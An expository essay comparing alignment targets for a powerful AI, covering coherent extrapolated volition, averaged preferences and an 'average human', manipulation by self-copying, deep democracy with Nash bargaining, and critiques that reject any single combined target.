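Yudkowsky also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the AI. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it is fair for him to own the world. Everyone else will advise the programmers to ignore Dennis, but they can't consistently ask to be favoured themselves. Deleting the adviser's name from every piece of advice leaves a general policy, and including everybody is an obvious candidate for that policy.

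Yudkowsky made the same point by imagining members of al-Qaeda who are building an AI and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same work. They can't tell him to follow the Quran, because he wouldn't. They could tell him not to trust his present opinions, to work out what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world. Yudkowsky concluded that he should himself follow the advice he would want the al-Qaeda programmers to follow.

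The writer who proposed the Nobel winners was not persuaded. He would want al-Qaeda to include everyone if it were building the AI, but he trusted his own judgement that Nobel winners were better than humanity as a whole. A reader replied that a programmer doesn't know which parts of his own morality are mistaken. This reply is persuasive about a programmer's private convictions, but less so about whether to leave out known murderers, because almost everyone would give the same advice on that.

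An average human gives people less to fight over than a named person does, but more than CEV, because the method of averaging can favour some groups. CEV has a comparable weakness in how much agreement it requires. One forum writer points out that if the AI needs nearly everyone's agreement, a small minority who think death is good for people could stop it from ending ageing. If it needs too little agreement, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% for fun. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to do it would help in the second case, though he later made that rule optional.

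CEV has one clear advantage in the worst case, because the AI can shut down if idealised people want nothing in common. An average human always has some preference, however much the people being averaged disagree.

### Trying targets until one pleases

If the first target turns out badly, the builders may want to try another. Yudkowsky warned that searching through acceptable targets for one that especially suits the builders is gerrymandering, like redrawing electoral districts to help one party. He thought programmers should get about three tries.

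He put the influence of three tries at 1.6 bits. A choice between two options carries one bit, and a choice among three carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6. He thought that builders who needed a second try had demanded too little of themselves and should rethink their whole approach before trying again. Even then, he would rather they continue and face accusations of gerrymandering than give up and let humanity die.

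The limit guards against error as well as unfairness. Suppose the builders check each outcome before switching the AI on, and wrongly approve a bad one 5% of the time. If they check three bad outcomes, they have about a 14% chance of approving at least one. If they check sixteen, the chance is about 56%.

Using an average human as the target makes gerrymandering easy to hide. If building one involves ten settings, such as whom to include and when to idealise, with two reasonable choices each, there are 1,024 possible average humans, and picking the one they like best gives the builders 10 bits of influence. They could still truthfully say they had tried only one kind of target. To respect Yudkowsky's limit, they would have to fix the settings before seeing any results.

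He did allow one kind of search, in which the AI could try a few definitions of what humanity "wants" until one produced a coherent answer, as long as it looked only for coherence. Builders can't use this exception for averaged preferences, because every version of the average is coherent.

### People who copy themselves

Any target that counts people gives them a reason to increase their numbers. Wei Dai's post is set in 2045, a week before CEV starts. A villain called Dr Evil, who can scan his brain and run it as a program, makes a trillion copies of himself. He gives each copy a slightly different experience so that it counts as a separate person, and compresses them all to fit on his computers. This leaves the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the total weight.

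Wei Dai points out in a comment that a prototype human made by averaging everyone is open to the same attack, in which Dr Evil makes a trillion copies of himself. Suppose he scores 100 for cruelty and each of eight billion other people scores 10. With the copies included, the average is 99.3. If the target were instead one person drawn at random, it would be one of his copies more than 99% of the time, and if every person received an equal share of the world, the copies would get more than 99% of it. Only a target that names particular people is safe from this attack, because it leaves out the copies.

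Someone could gain control of CEV without intending any harm. One reader imagines a scientist who splits into trillions of copies to test different hypotheses and plans to merge them again afterwards. If CEV happened to start before the copies merged, the scientist would control it.

The builders could count only the people alive at some earlier date, such as 2000. A reader asked why 2000 would be fairer than 1900, since some groups grew much faster than others between those dates. Another forum writer suggested keeping the total weight fixed. Once somebody had made minds to manipulate the AI, new minds would start with no weight and could receive it only from their parents. Dr Evil's trillion copies would then share his single vote. This seems the better solution, though a child whose parents refused to pass on any weight would have no say. An average human calculated with the same weights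 would be equally protected against manipulation by copying.

### Deep democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, considers people who would most like the AI to share their own values. They may be unable to arrange that, think it wrong, or fear a race in which everyone tries to do the same. As the next-best option, he recommends what he calls deep democracy, in which the AI follows a process that responds to every detail of what every person values.

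Unlike ordinary voting, deep democracy takes account of how much people care. A majority of 51% can't simply get its way, and someone with very unusual values can expect them to have some place in the future. John also sees it as insurance, because nobody knows which moral theory is right. If a few things are vastly more valuable than everything else, giving every view a share makes the future more likely to contain some of them.

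In the discussion of his post, a critic asked how this would work if 1% of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49% wanted to spread nature through space, and 50% cared about neither. A supporter answered that the two groups could agree to spread nature without creatures that suffer. They might also trade across issues, so that each group gets its way on the issues it cares about most.

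Averaged preferences could count as a form of deep democracy, because they include the strength of every wish. A constructed average human couldn't, because it would have about a hundredth of the concern for wild animals felt by the 1% who care about them, and would probably never think of the compromise.

The supporter wanted to use Nash bargaining, which starts from a default, the outcome if people fail to agree. It considers only options that leave no one worse off than the default, and picks the one with the largest product of people's gains over the default.

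The choice of default can decide the result. One commenter, who had helped to build software for bargaining between moral views, gave an example. Compared with carrying on as now, option A gives two views gains of 2 and 10, and option B gives them gains of 4 and 6. Multiplying each option's gains gives 20 for A and 24 for B, so B wins. If the default is instead the worst possible future, which the first view considers 10,000 units worse than the present and the second considers 2 units worse, the products become 10,002 × 12 for A and 10,004 × 8 for B. A then wins by about 120,000 to 80,000. Because the first view cares most about avoiding the disaster, its preference for B hardly counts.

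Another critic thought the proposal was close to good by definition, since nobody objects to a process that responds well to everyone, but any actual process has to make trade-offs. He suggested that trade already combines people's wishes in fine detail, and that sharing wealth more equally might achieve much of what John wants.

### Bargaining with people who want others hurt

The forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a more dangerous problem, in which people who want to hurt others can have an advantage if an AI lets extrapolated people bargain. An AI with a target chosen on behalf of a group may then be worse for some members of that group than an AI that is indifferent to everybody.

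Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem bargain over what an AI will do. Cem thinks that Ana and Ben are heretics who deserve to suffer, and idealisation hasn't changed his mind. Ana and Ben each score a painless death as 0 and anything worse as negative. If the three can't agree, the AI will pick one of them at random and act only on that person's wishes. Ana and Ben would each choose good lives for all three, and Cem would choose full punishment for Ana and Ben.

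| | Ana | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives for all | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Limited punishment | −5 | −5 | 6 |
| Full punishment | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| Default (the draw) | −26.7 | −26.7 | 3.3 |

Cem rejects good lives for all because the draw is worth 3.3 to him. Ana and Ben reject full punishment. All three prefer limited punishment to the draw, so Nash bargaining selects it. Ana and Ben would have been better off if an AI that cared only about paperclips had killed them painlessly.

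Cem gets his way because he is cruel. If he were only selfish, taking everything and leaving the others dead, the draw would be worth 6.7 to Ana and she would accept nothing worse. If he were crueller still, with his full punishment scoring −1,000, the draw would be worth −327 to her and she would accept almost anything to avoid it.

A harmless default would protect Ana. Suppose the AI leaves everyone alone if the talks fail, an outcome worth 5 to Ana, 5 to Ben and 2 to Cem. Ana and Ben can then refuse any punishment. But Cem can also refuse good lives for all, so the AI would do nothing to improve anyone's life.

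### Whether averaging avoids the problem

Averaging preferences seems to avoid the problem completely, because nobody can threaten to walk away. The scores add up to 20 for good lives for all, −4 for limited punishment and −190 for full punishment, so good lives for all wins easily. It would take six people like Cem to change that.

This holds only if the builders can measure how strongly each person feels. If they can't, they may have to rescale everyone's scores, and the threat returns. Under the range rule, limited punishment lowers Ana's and Ben's scores by only 0.14 each, because full punishment would be so much worse, while it raises Cem's by 0.6. Limited punishment wins by 2.33 to 2, and it also wins under the variance rule. Under both rules, the more terrible Cem's favourite outcome is for Ana and Ben, the less weight the AI gives to their objection to a milder one.

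Leaving full punishment off the list would solve this, but somebody would have to decide which options are too cruel to consider. Harsanyi's rule of ignoring malicious preferences would also work by excluding Cem's scores, but then somebody would have to decide which preferences are malicious.

Constructing an average human involves no bargaining and no rescaling of scores. If it combined the traits of Ana, Ben and Cem, it would have a third of Cem's hatred and would probably let the other two live well. In this respect it is safer than a bargain. Its weakness is that Ana would have no separate say in its decisions. If most people mildly despised heretics, the average human would too, and Ana's fear of punishment would affect its decision only as far as it cared about her.

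Yudkowsky's original version of CEV would probably protect Ana too, because strong objections can block a proposal and Cem couldn't threaten anyone. A version that replaced the rule about objections with bargaining would lose this protection.

### Objections to any single target

Some researchers think that builders shouldn't combine people's values into one target. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think that people's goals really do conflict, and that societies survive because they have ways to settle conflicts. They reject the view that society has one deep objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. They associate this view with Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, among others. Trying to align everybody may end with one group imposing its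 values on the rest.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that pooled preferences may not match people's welfare or what they would accept. It also argues that nobody could work out the best way to satisfy all these preferences, and that people would have reasons to misreport them. It recommends many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and could agree on them without sharing values.

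Both papers stress that good behaviour depends on the situation. Leibo and colleagues point out that a program for writing comedy shouldn't behave like a teaching assistant. If people want a lot of swearing from the first and none from the second, an AI that swore moderately everywhere would suit nobody. This counts against averaging behaviour, but not against averaging preferences over whole outcomes, since almost everyone would prefer an AI that swears in comedy clubs and not in classrooms.

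The objection about real conflict is more serious, because averaging gives Ana no way to appeal. She can protest, find allies or leave in a society with courts, elections and rival powers, but she has nobody to complain to under a single AI that already acts on everyone's averaged preferences, including hers.

Whether many AIs with agreed roles could replace a single target depends on how power is distributed among them. Rules between people work partly because no individual can defeat everyone else. If one AI became far stronger than the others, nobody could hold it to its role, and its builders would still have had to choose its goals. Negotiating the standards also requires a default outcome for when the parties can't agree. A company that already owned the strongest AI could refuse any standard that left it worse off than no agreement, so it would have the same kind of advantage as Cem.
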